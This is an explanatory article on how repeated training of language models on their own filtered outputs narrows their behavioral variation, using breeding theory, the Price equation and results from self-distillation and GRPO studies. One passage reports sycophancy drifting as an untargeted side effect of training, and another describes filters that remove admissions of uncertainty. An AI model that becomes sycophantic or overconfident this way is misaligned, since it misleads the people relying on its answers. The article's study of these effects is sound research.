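# Loss of behavioral variation when language models are repeatedly trained on their own filtered outputs

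## How a model is trained on its own selected outputs

A language model writes by picking one token (a word or part of a word) after another, partly at random, so the same prompt can yield different answers. In self-filtering, developers sample many answers from a model, keep those that pass or score best on some filter, and train the model further on them. They often repeat this several times. Each round tends to improve whatever the filter measures, but it also tends to narrow the model's range of behavior. Breeders of animals and plants have selected in a similar way for much longer and have named two of the results. The Bulmer effect is a fall in genetic variance that largely reverses when selection stops, and a selection limit is the point at which further selection no longer changes the trait. The parallel matters for AI safety because developers may later want to select for safer behavior,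 and they will then be choosing among the outputs of a model whose range of behavior has already been narrowed by earlier rounds.

### The loop

For example, a model might write 16 answers to each of 1,000 arithmetic problems. A checker then selects the best answers. In this case, it is a short program that keeps the correct ones by comparing the last number in each answer with the known solution. The developers fine-tune the model on the selected answers, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make those answers more probable. The new model writes 16 new answers to each problem, and the process repeats. Each cycle of sampling, selecting and retraining is called a round, and the successive models form a lineage.

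Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, ran such a loop on a model that writes complete video game projects from a one-paragraph brief. The model wrote eight candidates per brief, a game engine tried to launch each one, and the researchers trained the model on those that launched without errors, alongside a fixed set of reference projects. On four families of games held out of training, the share of candidates that launched rose from 8.8% before the loop to 13.6%, 30.9% and 42.2% after one, two and three rounds. The first round's improvement vanished when the researchers replaced the launch test with a lenient check that accepts almost everything and trained on the same number of projects.

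Commercial developers use the same loop. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes four rounds of it for a model that handles images and text. But Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in its area.

### What selection does in each method

Rejection sampling means drawing many outputs and discarding those that fail a test. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning then retrains the model on the outputs that pass. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, write the retraining step as maximizing the sum of log π(a|x) over the kept prompt-answer pairs, where π(a|x) is the probability that the model gives answer a to prompt x. For example, a model might give one correct solution 20% of the time, a different correct solution 5% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise.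 If retraining copied the filtered answers perfectly, the new model would give the two solutions 80% and 20% of the time and never be wrong. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves more generally that a learner that minimizes its prediction error on filtered text ends up with the filtered distribution, or the closest one it can represent, though real retraining falls far short of this ideal.

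Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring of n answers to each prompt, so every prompt contributes an answer even if all n are poor, whereas a pass/fail test may keep none. A developer can use best-of-n without any training, by showing users only the top answer, or can repeatedly train the model on the top answers. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes a version in which the model writes 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, and a reward model (a network that assigns each response a quality score) selects one per prompt. The current model trains on those 2,048 responses before the next iteration begins. Meta used much the same method for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), sampling each time from the most recent model.

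Self-distillation trains a model to imitate itself, and it doesn't require a checker. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems and trained the model on them without testing whether any were correct. Selection occurred token by token during sampling, where truncation excluded improbable tokens and temperature controlled how evenly the draws spread over the rest. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review a different form, on-policy self-distillation. The model answers a problem, and a copy of it that is also given the reference solution computes its own probabilities for each next token in that answer. Training then uses every answer and moves the model's probabilities toward the copy's, so the copy's extra information makes some tokens more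 likely and others less likely.

On-policy reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own outputs. The "policy" is the model, and "on-policy" means that the developer continually draws new training samples from its current version. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular method, the model answers each prompt several times. Each answer is given an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two answers in a group of eight are correct and receive a reward of 1 while the rest receive 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of the correct answers and lowers that of the wrong ones, whereas rejection sampling only leaves the wrong ones out of training.

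Researchers disagree about how much the wrong answers contribute. On mathematics benchmarks, Xiong and colleagues measured 56.3% accuracy for GRPO, 52.3% for plain rejection sampling and 56.1% for a refined version of rejection sampling. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found GRPO 10.9 points ahead of rejection sampling on a counting task. Chaudhry sampled the rejection-sampling data for that comparison only once, from the starting model. Sampling fresh data over three rounds closed 3.2 points of the gap. In the comparison with breeding, GRPO corresponds to many small rounds of selection (300 in Chaudhry's runs), with a penalty for wrong answers.

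### The breeder's equation

A trait is anything measurable about an individual, such as a cow's milk yield. A herd has a mean yield and a variance around it. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. In truncation selection, the breeder ranks the animals and breeds only from those above a cut-off. In an example from Macmillan's *Predicting the Response to Selection*, a herd averages 80 liters of milk and the farmer breeds from cows that average 120. The difference between the two averages, 40 liters, is the selection differential, S.

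The calves will not average 120 liters when they grow up, because good feed and luck helped to make their mothers exceptional. Heritability, h², is the fraction of the parents' advantage that offspring inherit on average. The breeder's equation gives the response to selection, R, which is the change in the mean from one generation to the next:

R = h²S

If h² is 0.3 and the farmer chooses bulls of equal merit, then R = 0.3 × 40 = 12, and the next generation averages 92 liters.

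Selection intensity, i, is the differential measured in standard deviations. If yields in this herd have a standard deviation of 20 liters, the farmer's intensity is 40/20 = 2, roughly what a breeder achieves by keeping the top 5%. The best of 16 scores from a normal distribution is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, so selection in a best-of-16 loop is nearly as intense as the farmer's. Walsh (2016) rewrites the equation as a product of intensity, the accuracy with which the breeder's measurement predicts what an animal passes on, and the usable variation. For the herd, the response is 2 × 0.55 × 11, or about 12 liters again. Narrowing could matter for later selection because the response approaches zero as usable variation does, however strict the cut-off.

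### From herds to lineages

The terms carry over to language models as follows.

| In a herd | In a model lineage |
|---|---|
| One cow | One sampled answer |
| The herd | All the answers sampled in a round |
| Milk yield | Any scored property of an answer |
| Breeding only from the best cows | Training only on the best answers |
| Inheritance through genes | Retraining |
| Generation | Round |
| Heritability | Share of the kept answers' advantage that the next model reproduces |

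The term "heritability" can reasonably be used here because *An exact form of the breeder's equation* defines it as the slope of a line that predicts offspring from parents, which does not require genes. The loop of Zhou and colleagues gives a rough figure. About 8% of the first model's candidates launched on the training games, so keeping only those gave a selection differential of about 92 percentage points. The response on held-out games was 4.8 points, so the ratio of response to differential was about 0.05. In the next round, the response was 17.3 points and the differential could not exceed 100, so the ratio was at least 0.17. These ratios mix two sets of games and a growing pool of kept projects, but they suggest that heritability in a lineage of models depends on the training recipe and can jump between rounds.

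In other training loops, too, some of the advantage seen at selection is not passed on to the trained model. In *Selection Is Not Learning*, Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which a model generates its own tasks and trains on them. In two of these systems, the answers chosen as training targets had less support among fresh responses than among the responses used to choose them, by 8.60 and 4.10 points, so part of their apparent merit was luck. In a third system, 60 of 96 updates on valid tasks failed to make the correct answer more likely.

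A trait's mean can also change without selection on that trait. When Zhang and colleagues trained one model on unchecked solutions, its score on a programming benchmark rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Geneticists would call such a shift transmission bias, which the simple equation does not include.

In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) applied the breeder's equation to image generators. They retrained a model repeatedly on its own pictures and treated the amount of fine detail as the trait. At a high setting of guidance, which makes pictures follow their prompts more closely, detail changed over six rounds as if someone had bred only from the most detailed 5%. The researchers did not discard any pictures, however, and they appear to have chosen the cut-offs to match the curves. The result therefore shows that the equation can describe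 how a trait changes over repeated retraining, but not that it can predict the change, and it comes from image generators rather than language models.

The main weakness of the analogy is that one set of weights produces the whole population. Each cow carries her own genes, so genes may leave the herd when the farmer stops breeding from her. Sixteen answers from a model differ only because of random draws, and deleting one doesn't change the weights. Only retraining does, and retraining on arithmetic may also change how the model answers questions about medicine. Outputs also don't mate. Mating shuffles animals' genes into new combinations every generation, and much of the theory of variance under selection depends on that shuffling, whereas the next model trains on all the kept answers at once. Breeders' h² includes only the genetic effects that add up reliably across matings. A closer match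 may be the broader measure that *Greater climate change adaptation potential in populations of Quercus macrocarpa* applied to bur oaks without controlled crosses, which includes all genetic effects, even those that depend on particular combinations of genes.

Developers can choose which weights each round of training starts from. Xiong and colleagues continue from the current weights. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes experiments that restart every round from the same original model, so earlier rounds influence later ones only through the text they produced. Zhou and colleagues also restart each round. After a restart, a behavior that the filter removed from the text may still be present in the model's weights.

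### Variation in what, and on which prompts

Saying that a model has lost variation is ambiguous, because its answers can vary within a prompt (different tries at the same question) or between prompts. If a model is right 90% of the time on one prompt and 10% of the time on another, and correct answers count as 1 and wrong ones as 0, the variance over all its answers is 0.25, of which 0.09 is within prompts and 0.16 is between them. A model that is right half the time on both prompts has the same total variance, but all of it is within prompts. Best-of-n can use only the variation within prompts, because it compares only answers to the same prompt. GRPO has the same restriction. When all eight answers in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. In Chaudhry's mixed-difficulty runs, such groups rose from 26–29% of the total early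 in training to 61–70% at the end.

A filter that keeps every correct answer also shifts the mix of prompts toward easier ones. In Chaudhry's mixed set, 34 out of 100 prompts were hard, but only 595 of the 7,961 kept answers came from them. One remedy is to cap the number of answers kept per question. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains models for weather reporting, keeps at most two. Some filters instead reward agreement directly. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) favors questions on which the model's sampled answers already reach the same conclusion.

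A model's outputs can vary in style without varying in a trait that matters for safety, such as admitting uncertainty. One model might phrase the same confident guess in 16 ways and never say "I am not sure." Another might produce 16 nearly identical paragraphs, half of which end by admitting doubt. A measure of text diversity would rank the first model higher, but a developer who wants a model to admit doubt could select examples of it only from the second model's outputs.

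A filter can also change a trait it wasn't designed to select for. A checker that accepts only the right number rejects "I don't know" along with every wrong answer. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) warns that training a model on answers it checked itself may make it more confident in flawed reasoning. Zephyrus-R1's filter prefers shorter answers among the correct ones, which can select against caveats because they add length. In *Never Stop Thinking*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a voice assistant using a filter that checked correctness and brevity, among other things, but not whether the assistant looked up information before the user had finished speaking. That behavior drifted from round to round. When they then used reinforcement learning with a reward that also ignored timing, early lookups fell from 100% to 21% of the relevant episodes, with no loss of correctness.

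Suppose several rounds of filtering for correct answers have left a model that almost never admits uncertainty. To correct this, its developers begin selecting answers that do admit it. Does the earlier loss of variation make the correction harder or easier?

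## Why each round of filtering leaves less variation

A few lines of algebra can show how filtering removes variation, which is part of the reason each round leaves less. The algebra starts by assuming that each new model copies the filtered outputs perfectly, but real models don't, and the difference matters a good deal.

### Filtering as reweighting

Let p(y) be the probability that the current model gives output y to some prompt, and let w(y) be the filter's weight for that output, which rises with the output's score. A model that copies the filtered outputs perfectly will give y with probability

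p_next(y) = p(y) w(y) / W

where W is the average weight over the current model's outputs. Dividing by W makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A pass/fail checker has weights of 1 and 0, so W is simply the share of outputs that pass: 0.25 in the earlier example, where filtering turned 20% and 5% into 80% and 20%. A softer filter has weights in between, so poor outputs become rarer without disappearing at once.

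The rule only multiplies, so an output with probability zero stays at zero, however good it would have been. Repeated rounds also compound, so if one output has twice the weight of another, ten rounds multiply its frequency relative to the other by 1,024. *SIFR* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an image generator concentrates on the highest-reward pictures and eventually collapses when developers repeatedly weight each picture by its reward and retrain.

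### Why gains depend on variance

The algebra is simplest with exponential weights, w(y) = e^(b·s(y)), where s(y) is the score and b is the strength of selection. At b = 0 all weights are equal and nothing changes. As b increases, the log-probability of each output changes at the rate

d/db log p_b(y) = s(y) − E_b[s]

where p_b is the reweighted distribution and E_b[s] is its average score. An output therefore gains probability if it scores above the current average and loses it otherwise. Multiplying each output's score by the change in its probability, and adding up, gives the change in the average score:

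d/db E_b[s] = Var_b(s)

So the average score rises at a rate equal to its own variance, a result that *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) also derives. Putting any other trait t in place of the score in that sum gives

d/db E_b[t] = Cov_b(t, s)

The covariance of two traits is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when outputs with more of one trait tend to have more of the other.

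For any filter shape, the change in a trait's average over a whole round equals the trait's covariance with w/W. Suppose 20% of a model's answers contain a bulleted list, and 60% of those pass a correctness check, compared with 30% of the rest. Then 36% of all answers pass, and the share with lists rises from 20% to 33%, even though the check does not test for lists.

Biologists know this relation as part of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived it for language models and tested it in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They trained a small model on school arithmetic problems with GRPO and followed 15 of its internal features, recurring patterns of activity that a separate network had identified. Over 20 updates, the predicted changes in these features correlated with the measured ones at 0.98. The equation also accounted for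 changes in sycophancy, which the reward did not target. The test weighted each output by its probability after an update divided by its probability before. Because these weights can be calculated only after the update, the equation can't forecast a change by itself. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) attempts forecasts with an approximate version, in which a feature changes by roughly the learning rate times its covariance with the reward.

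*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found in experiments that the variance of the reward strongly correlated with how fast reinforcement learning raised a language model's reward. A more accurate reward model could produce a worse result than a less accurate one after the same amount of training if it gave most outputs similar scores.

### Why variance runs out

Filtering raises the average score only by shifting probability from lower-scoring outputs to higher-scoring ones, so the model must produce both for the average to rise. Each round makes the lower-scoring outputs rarer, which leaves less probability to shift in the next round.

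If the score has a maximum, its variance must approach zero as selection continues. The average score rises at a rate equal to the variance, so the variance added up over all the selection applied can't exceed the distance from the starting average to the maximum. If the variance stayed above some fixed level, the average would eventually exceed the maximum.

When the behavior a filter favors starts out rare, variation can grow at first and shrink only once that behavior is common. Suppose a model answers correctly 10% of the time, and a soft filter keeps correct answers twice as often as wrong ones. If each new model copies the filtered outputs perfectly, the odds of a correct answer double each round, and accuracy goes from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64%, 78%, 88% and 93%. The variance of this right-or-wrong score first grows from 0.09 to about 0.25, then shrinks to 0.06. The gains in accuracy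 also shrink, from 17 points in the fourth round to under 6 in the seventh.

Variation also shrinks because test scores have a maximum and a model can produce only a limited number of samples in which to find improvements. If scores followed a perfect normal distribution, which has no highest value, weighting samples exponentially by score would keep raising the average without reducing the spread.

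### Keeping the top 10%: two kinds of student

A cut-off narrows even a normal curve, and quickly. Suppose that scores follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that developers keep the top 10%. The cut-off lies at 1.28. The kept outputs average 1.755, which is the selection intensity, and their variance is

1 + (1.28 × 1.755) − 1.755² ≈ 0.17

so one round removes about 83% of the variance in the score. Normal curves are not unusual in this respect. *Mean Estimation from Coarse Data* (2026) reports simulations in which cut-offs also reduced the variance of several other common distributions, though one with a heavy enough upper tail can escape the rule.

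What happens in later rounds depends on the student, meaning the model that learns from the kept outputs. Imagine a student that learns only the average and the spread of the kept scores and then produces a fresh normal curve with those two values. Its standard deviation is the square root of 0.17, or 0.41. The second round therefore gains 1.755 × 0.41 = 0.72, the third 0.30 and the fourth 0.12. The gains form a geometric series, and their total is

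1.755 / (1 − 0.41) ≈ 2.98

(using unrounded figures), so this lineage never gets past 2.98 original standard deviations, however long it runs.

This limit is a known problem in numerical optimization. *SN-EDA* (2026) concerns algorithms that search for good solutions by sampling from a normal curve, keeping the best samples and refitting the curve. Under the same formula, their progress cannot exceed 2.28 standard deviations when they keep the top 35%, even on a slope where solutions keep improving in the same direction. A gentler filter leaves more variance after each round but still ends up lower, because each round gains much less. With the 35% cut-off, the algorithm must multiply the variance by at least 3.47 every round to replace what the filter removes and keep moving.

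Now imagine a student that copies the kept scores exactly. The top 10% of the top 10% is the top 1% of the original outputs, so three rounds amount to keeping the top 0.1% in one go. The two students start from the same scores and face the same filter:

| Round | Exact copy: mean | Exact copy: variance | Refitted curve: mean | Refitted curve: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 | 0.169 | 1.76 | 0.169 |
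| 2 | 2.67 | 0.097 | 2.48 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 3.37 | 0.068 | 2.77 | 0.005 |

After three rounds, the exact copier has a higher average score than the refitting student and about 14 times as much variance left. This is because the kept scores have a sharp lower edge at the cut-off and a long, thin tail above it, and later rounds select from that tail. A normal curve refitted to these scores has the right mean and variance but a much shorter upper tail. In the original model, about 3 outputs in 100,000 score at least 4. After three rounds, such outputs make up about 3% of what the exact copier produces. For the refitting student, they lie more than 17 standard deviations above the mean, so it almost never produces them, even though the filter never rejected any.

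The amount of narrowing therefore depends on both the filter and the student, so a developer can't work out how much variation is left just by knowing how strict the filter was. Language models don't closely resemble either student. They can represent lopsided distributions, but because they generalize from a limited sample, they may drop rare outputs or bring back some that the filter removed.

*BOND* (2024) describes a method that trains a language model to match exactly the best of n outputs from a reference copy of itself, and periodically updates that copy to a newer version of the model. If the match were perfect, three rounds of best-of-4 would equal one round of best-of-64. In the experiments, repeated rounds with n = 2 or 4 kept raising the reward, whereas with a fixed reference the reward leveled off early for n = 4, 8 and even 16.

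A student's errors can also add variation, much as mutation does in breeding. Yoon and colleagues include this in their breeding model of image generators, where every round adds noise that later rounds can select on. The variance then settles above zero. With a top-10% cut-off, their formula gives a variance 1.2 times that of the noise, and the average keeps rising by about a third of the noise's standard deviation per round.

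### Loss by chance

So far the probabilities have been exact, but in practice the student learns from a limited number of kept outputs, which may omit a rare behavior by chance. Suppose a behavior appears in one output per 1,000 and developers keep 1,000 outputs at random. The probability that none of them shows the behavior is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. A student that copied such a sample exactly would never produce the behavior. If the developers repeated the random draw every round, the probability that the behavior had vanished would be about 0.63 after three rounds and 0.84 after ten.

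Common behaviors are much less likely to be lost by chance. Drawing 1,000 outputs at random removes, on average, one thousandth of the variance in a yes-or-no trait, whereas keeping only the top 10% by score removes 83% of the variance in that score. Chance therefore mostly removes rare behaviors, while selection reduces any behavior that scores badly, even a common one.

Without a filter, only chance reduces variation. Researchers have studied this case as model collapse, the deterioration of models that train repeatedly on model-written data. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, report that a loop without human-written data eventually leaves the model with a single outcome, and that the probability of outcome i being the one left is p_i, its starting probability. In the simplest version of the loop, the two probabilities are equal because random draws favor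 no outcome, so each outcome's expected frequency stays at its starting value. Once only one outcome remains, every outcome's frequency is either 1 or 0, so its expected frequency is the probability that it survived. Quality has no influence on the result, so a bad answer that starts at 30% has a 30% chance of becoming the only one left.

In most real loops, sampling settings also favor some outputs over others, as they do in self-distillation. Xie and Hu point out that low temperatures remove rare outputs from the generated text.

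Chance affects loops that keep only one answer per prompt more than their total sample size suggests. If 20% of the correct answers to a problem use an unusual method, keeping one correct answer at random will lose that method 80% of the time. The method may still survive through other prompts if the student transfers it between problems.

Keeping more outputs reduces the loss of variation from chance but not the loss from selection. An experimenter can separate the two by running a second loop for comparison that keeps the same number of outputs but chooses them at random.

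### The theorem on curated data

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) turned the budget argument into a theorem in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their setup is based on image services that show users several pictures and let them choose one. In each round, the model produces sets of K outputs, and a user picks one from each set with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the output's reward. The next model trains on the picks. As K grows, this approaches the exponential reweighting above with b = 1 per round. In that limit, the model after t rounds matches the ideal result of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty coefficient is 1/t, so each extra round has the same effect as lowering this penalty.

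The theorem needs several assumptions. The model can represent any distribution and fits the picks exactly, as if it had unlimited samples. It trains on nothing else, and the reward never changes. No output of the first model exceeds some maximum reward r*, and the first model has a positive probability of getting as close to r* as one likes. Under these conditions, each round raises the average of e^r by at least

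((K − 1)/K) × Var(e^r) / e^(r*)

Each round of filtering raises the average of e^r, where r is the reward, by at least a fixed fraction of the current variance of e^r. This average can't exceed e^(r*), where r* is the maximum reward, so the variances of all the rounds have a finite sum and must shrink to zero. The average reward meanwhile approaches r*. If the first model also has a nonzero probability of reaching r* exactly, the successive models converge to the first model's distribution restricted to its top-scoring outputs.

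In that last result, the variance that vanishes is the variance of the reward. Outputs that share the top reward keep their original proportions. If the reward is correctness, a model that started out giving two correct solutions in a ratio of 4 to 1 still does so at the end. Perfect filtering for correctness would thus preserve the variety among correct answers. When experiments find that this variety shrinks, the cause must be something the theorem leaves out, such as chance or a student model that loses rare outputs.

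Reinforcement learning may also reduce variation. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analyzes a model as a weighted mixture of behaviors and notes that ordinary gradient training only resembles exact reweighting. In gradient training, the push on each behavior is its advantage over the average multiplied by its current share. If two equally correct solutions have shares of 20% and 5%, the more common one gets four times the push, so the ratio between their shares grows even though both earn the same reward.

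Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theorem on a generator of small photographs in ten classes. In each round they sampled 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane, the generator's output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. In a second run, the reward was the classifier's highest probability for any class. This reward did not explicitly favor any class, but the class proportions still drifted steadily apart, presumably because the classifier tends to assign higher confidence to some classes than others. As the covariance rule describes, the proportions changed because class correlated with the reward.

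In a third run, the researchers mixed real photographs into the training data every round. The classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before leveling off. A fixed share of reference data sets a minimum frequency for every behavior. For example, if half of each round's training data comes from the reference set and the model copies its training data perfectly, no output can become less than half as frequent as it is in the reference set.

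The theorem also describes a model that trains only on its own selected outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* extends the analysis to several models that train on one another's outputs, and finds that curating one model's data can then weaken or reverse that model's movement toward the curators' preferences.

### Filtering with several scores

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, dropped the assumption of a single reward. In their loop, each pick uses reward r₁ with probability q and reward r₂ otherwise. With many candidates per pick, one round gives

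p_next(y) = p(y) × [q·e^(r₁(y))/Z₁ + (1 − q)·e^(r₂(y))/Z₂]

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the current averages of e^(r₁) and e^(r₂).

Suppose one reward favors very short answers and the other very long ones. As short answers become rare, Z₁ falls, so each remaining short answer gets a larger weight whenever the first reward is in use. Short answers therefore make up a share of about q of the picks, however rare they have become. With only one reward, low-ranked outputs have no such protection. The protection depends on having many candidates, since a user can't pick a short answer if none is offered.

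The proof assumes that the two top-scoring groups do not overlap, that the first model produces both, and that all other outputs become less common every round. It also assumes limited leakage, which is the extent to which one reward still favors the other reward's group. If q is 0.5 and the leakage factor is 0.1 in both directions, the first group's long-run share is between 44% and 56%. This share approaches q as leakage shrinks. The variance of each reward stays above zero because the two groups differ on both rewards.

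Only a mixture of two peaks survives. Selection still removes everything between them and can still narrow each one. Both peaks persist only if they are far enough apart. In a simulation with points on a plane, the researchers moved the two optima closer together, and the model collapsed to a compromise between them when the distance reached about 2.

Falahati and colleagues measured the entropy of the classes in the ten-class photographs after 25 rounds. Entropy is zero when every picture belongs to one class and 2.30 when all ten are equally common. It was 0.03 with one reward, 1.10 with two equally weighted rewards and 1.69 with five. However, the balance between the rewards' weights mattered more than the theory suggests. With weights of 30% and 70%, the entropy was only 0.04, so the minority preference had almost disappeared from the output. A model that produced two classes in those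 proportions would have scored 0.61.

The researchers also ran 30 rounds on a small language model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, with one reward for helpfulness and another for safety. Selecting for only one made the model worse on the other, while alternating between them kept both at competitive levels. Alternating also kept the wording more varied, with about 60% of two-word sequences distinct, compared with 47–49% under a single reward.

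In a further experiment, Falahati and colleagues replaced the class-based rewards with three learned models that score picture quality. When they selected pictures without the model that scores aesthetics, using only the other two, the variance in aesthetic scores fell to about the level that single-reward selection produced. Mixtures that included the aesthetics model kept substantially more of that variance. Using several rewards therefore protects variation mainly in the traits those rewards measure.

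## How much narrowing has been measured in language models

Researchers mainly use four measures of a language model's variation: token entropy, distinct phrases, semantic diversity and pass@k. Training can narrow a model by one measure but not by another.

Token entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, averaged over all positions in the text. The entropy at a position is zero if the model always picks the same token and 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely. Because of the averaging, token entropy mostly reflects wording. Suppose a model writes 500-token solutions, and a single token determines which of two equally likely methods it uses. That token adds 0.0014 to the average. An equally likely choice between "so" and "thus" at every tenth token adds 0.069, about fifty times as much.

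Two common scores measure variety of phrasing. Distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that are unique. Self-BLEU-4 measures how much the answers to one prompt overlap in phrases of up to four words, so a high score means the answers are worded alike. Semantic diversity instead counts different strategies, such as an algebraic and a geometric proof, so researchers must first decide what counts as a strategy.

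Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With 16 attempts per problem, the first model solves almost every problem and the second still solves half. Of the four measures, pass@k at large k comes closest to measuring what later selection depends on, because a filter can keep only answers that the model produces. It measures only correctness, not traits such as admitting uncertainty.

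### Better on the first try, worse over sixteen

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, compared GRPO with a form of on-policy self-distillation. The model answers each question eight times, and its teacher, a slowly updated copy of the model, sees one of the correct answers as a demonstration. The researchers trained two models on multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, with three runs per setting. The average scores, in percent, were:

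| Model | Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation, one demonstration | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation, three demonstrations | 73.4 | 78.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Self-distillation, one demonstration | 69.1 | 75.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Self-distillation, three demonstrations | 68.7 | 75.3 |

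Robert and Qader present the first and third rows as Qwen3-8B before and after self-distillation, but in the original paper both rows describe trained models. They therefore show that self-distillation left less variation than GRPO did, but not how much either method removed from the starting model. The 1.5-point gain in pass@1 is smaller than the spread between GRPO runs (a standard deviation of 2.0 points), while the five-point deficit in pass@16 is well outside it. The deficit did not appear in materials science, where the self-distilled Olmo models had the higher pass@16.

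Multiple-choice questions make pass@16 harder to interpret, because a correct guess counts as a success. With four options, 16 random guesses include the right one 99% of the time. Part of GRPO's advantage may therefore come from more varied guesses rather than more ways of solving the problem.

On these questions, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO models despite their lower pass@16.

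Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, measured phrasing for the same self-distillation method, and they included the untrained model. They trained Qwen3-4B separately on each of five tasks:

| Task | Self-BLEU-4, before → after | Distinct-2, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 80.8 → 99.2 | 20.0 → 6.1 |
| Chemistry | 80.0 → 93.0 | 20.2 → 12.3 |
| Physics | 90.2 → 94.1 | 10.1 → 11.0 |
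| Materials science | 95.1 → 89.6 | 8.8 → 12.7 |
| Tool use | 97.3 → 92.6 | 9.4 → 12.7 |

After training on biology, the model's answers to a given question were nearly identical. Phrasing became more varied on materials science and tool use, and the two scores gave conflicting results on physics. The self-distilled model's accuracy on materials science collapsed late in training, so some of its added variety there may be poor text. Poor text can't explain all of it, because GRPO increased variety on the same task by nearly as much, and Zhao and colleagues report no such collapse with GRPO. These are single runs, but they show that training doesn't always make text more uniform, especially when the starting model's answers are already similar.

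### Variation that ignores the prompt

Entropy can also mislead because it doesn't show whether a model's answers depend on the question. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, separate the two using a standard identity from information theory:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

X is the prompt and Z is the model's written reasoning. H(Z) is the total variety of reasoning across all prompts. H(Z | X) is the variety of reasoning for the same prompt, which entropy metrics track. I(X; Z), the mutual information, is how much can be inferred about the prompt from the reasoning.

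Suppose there are four equally common kinds of problem, each needing a different plan. A model that always picks the matching plan has no variety within prompts, and its mutual information is 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. A model that picks a plan at random has the same total variety, but all of it is within prompts and the mutual information is zero. Wang and colleagues call this template collapse. The second model looks more varied when measured by entropy within prompts, although its plans are unrelated to the problems.

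To detect template collapse, the researchers calculated how probable each piece of reasoning would be under every prompt in the batch, then checked whether its own prompt gave the highest probability. With 64 prompts, a fully collapsed model would pass this check 1.6% of the time. They trained agents on tasks such as planning, mathematics and web navigation. A score based on mutual information had a correlation of +0.39 with final performance, while the correlations for entropy ranged from −0.11 to −0.14. None of these correlations is strong, but treating high entropy as a sign of healthy training would have been slightly worse than ignoring it.

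The researchers trace template collapse to prompts on which all of the model's attempts earn similar rewards. These prompts teach the model little about the task, but two common additions to the training objective, a penalty for moving away from the starting model and a bonus for entropy, apply equally strongly to every prompt. An entropy bonus can therefore keep answers varied even as they depend less on the question. Training only on the prompts with the most variable rewards improved performance and made answers depend more on the prompt.

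### Why demonstrations favor common answers

With perfect filtering for correctness, two equally correct solutions keep their original ratio. Nicolicioiu and colleagues prove that self-distillation with demonstrations can change this ratio even when training reaches its exact optimum. If π₀ is the starting model, the optimal trained model is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( E[i(y; d)] / (1 + β) )

where d is a correct demonstration, β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting model, and E averages over demonstrations. The term i(y; d) is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model finds answer y after seeing d. An answer gains probability if it resembles the demonstrations, and most demonstrations show the common solution.

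If a model gives one correct solution 20% of the time and another 5% of the time, four out of five demonstrations show the first. If a demonstration doubles the probability of the solution it shows and halves the other's, then with β = 0 the ratio between the two rises from 4 to 4 × 2^1.2, or about 9. The derivation assumes a fixed teacher, but in practice the teacher is updated from the student, so the imbalance can compound.

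The researchers tested the effect on a task in which strategies are easy to count. Each prompt describes a network in which chains of named nodes lead outward from a start, such as one chain of birds and another of fruits. The model must write out a path to a target that more than one chain can reach. During training, some valid routes are short and others long, so a model can score well by learning only the short ones. In 64 attempts per network, self-distilled versions of Qwen3-1.7B used fewer kinds of chain than GRPO-trained versions. Their first attempts were often good, but extra attempts added little. They also failed completely on a harder test, in which broken links blocked every route to one of the two targets. GRPO with a bonus for using different chains produced more variety and did better on that test. Guessing can't explain these results, though it might if the questions were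 multiple-choice.

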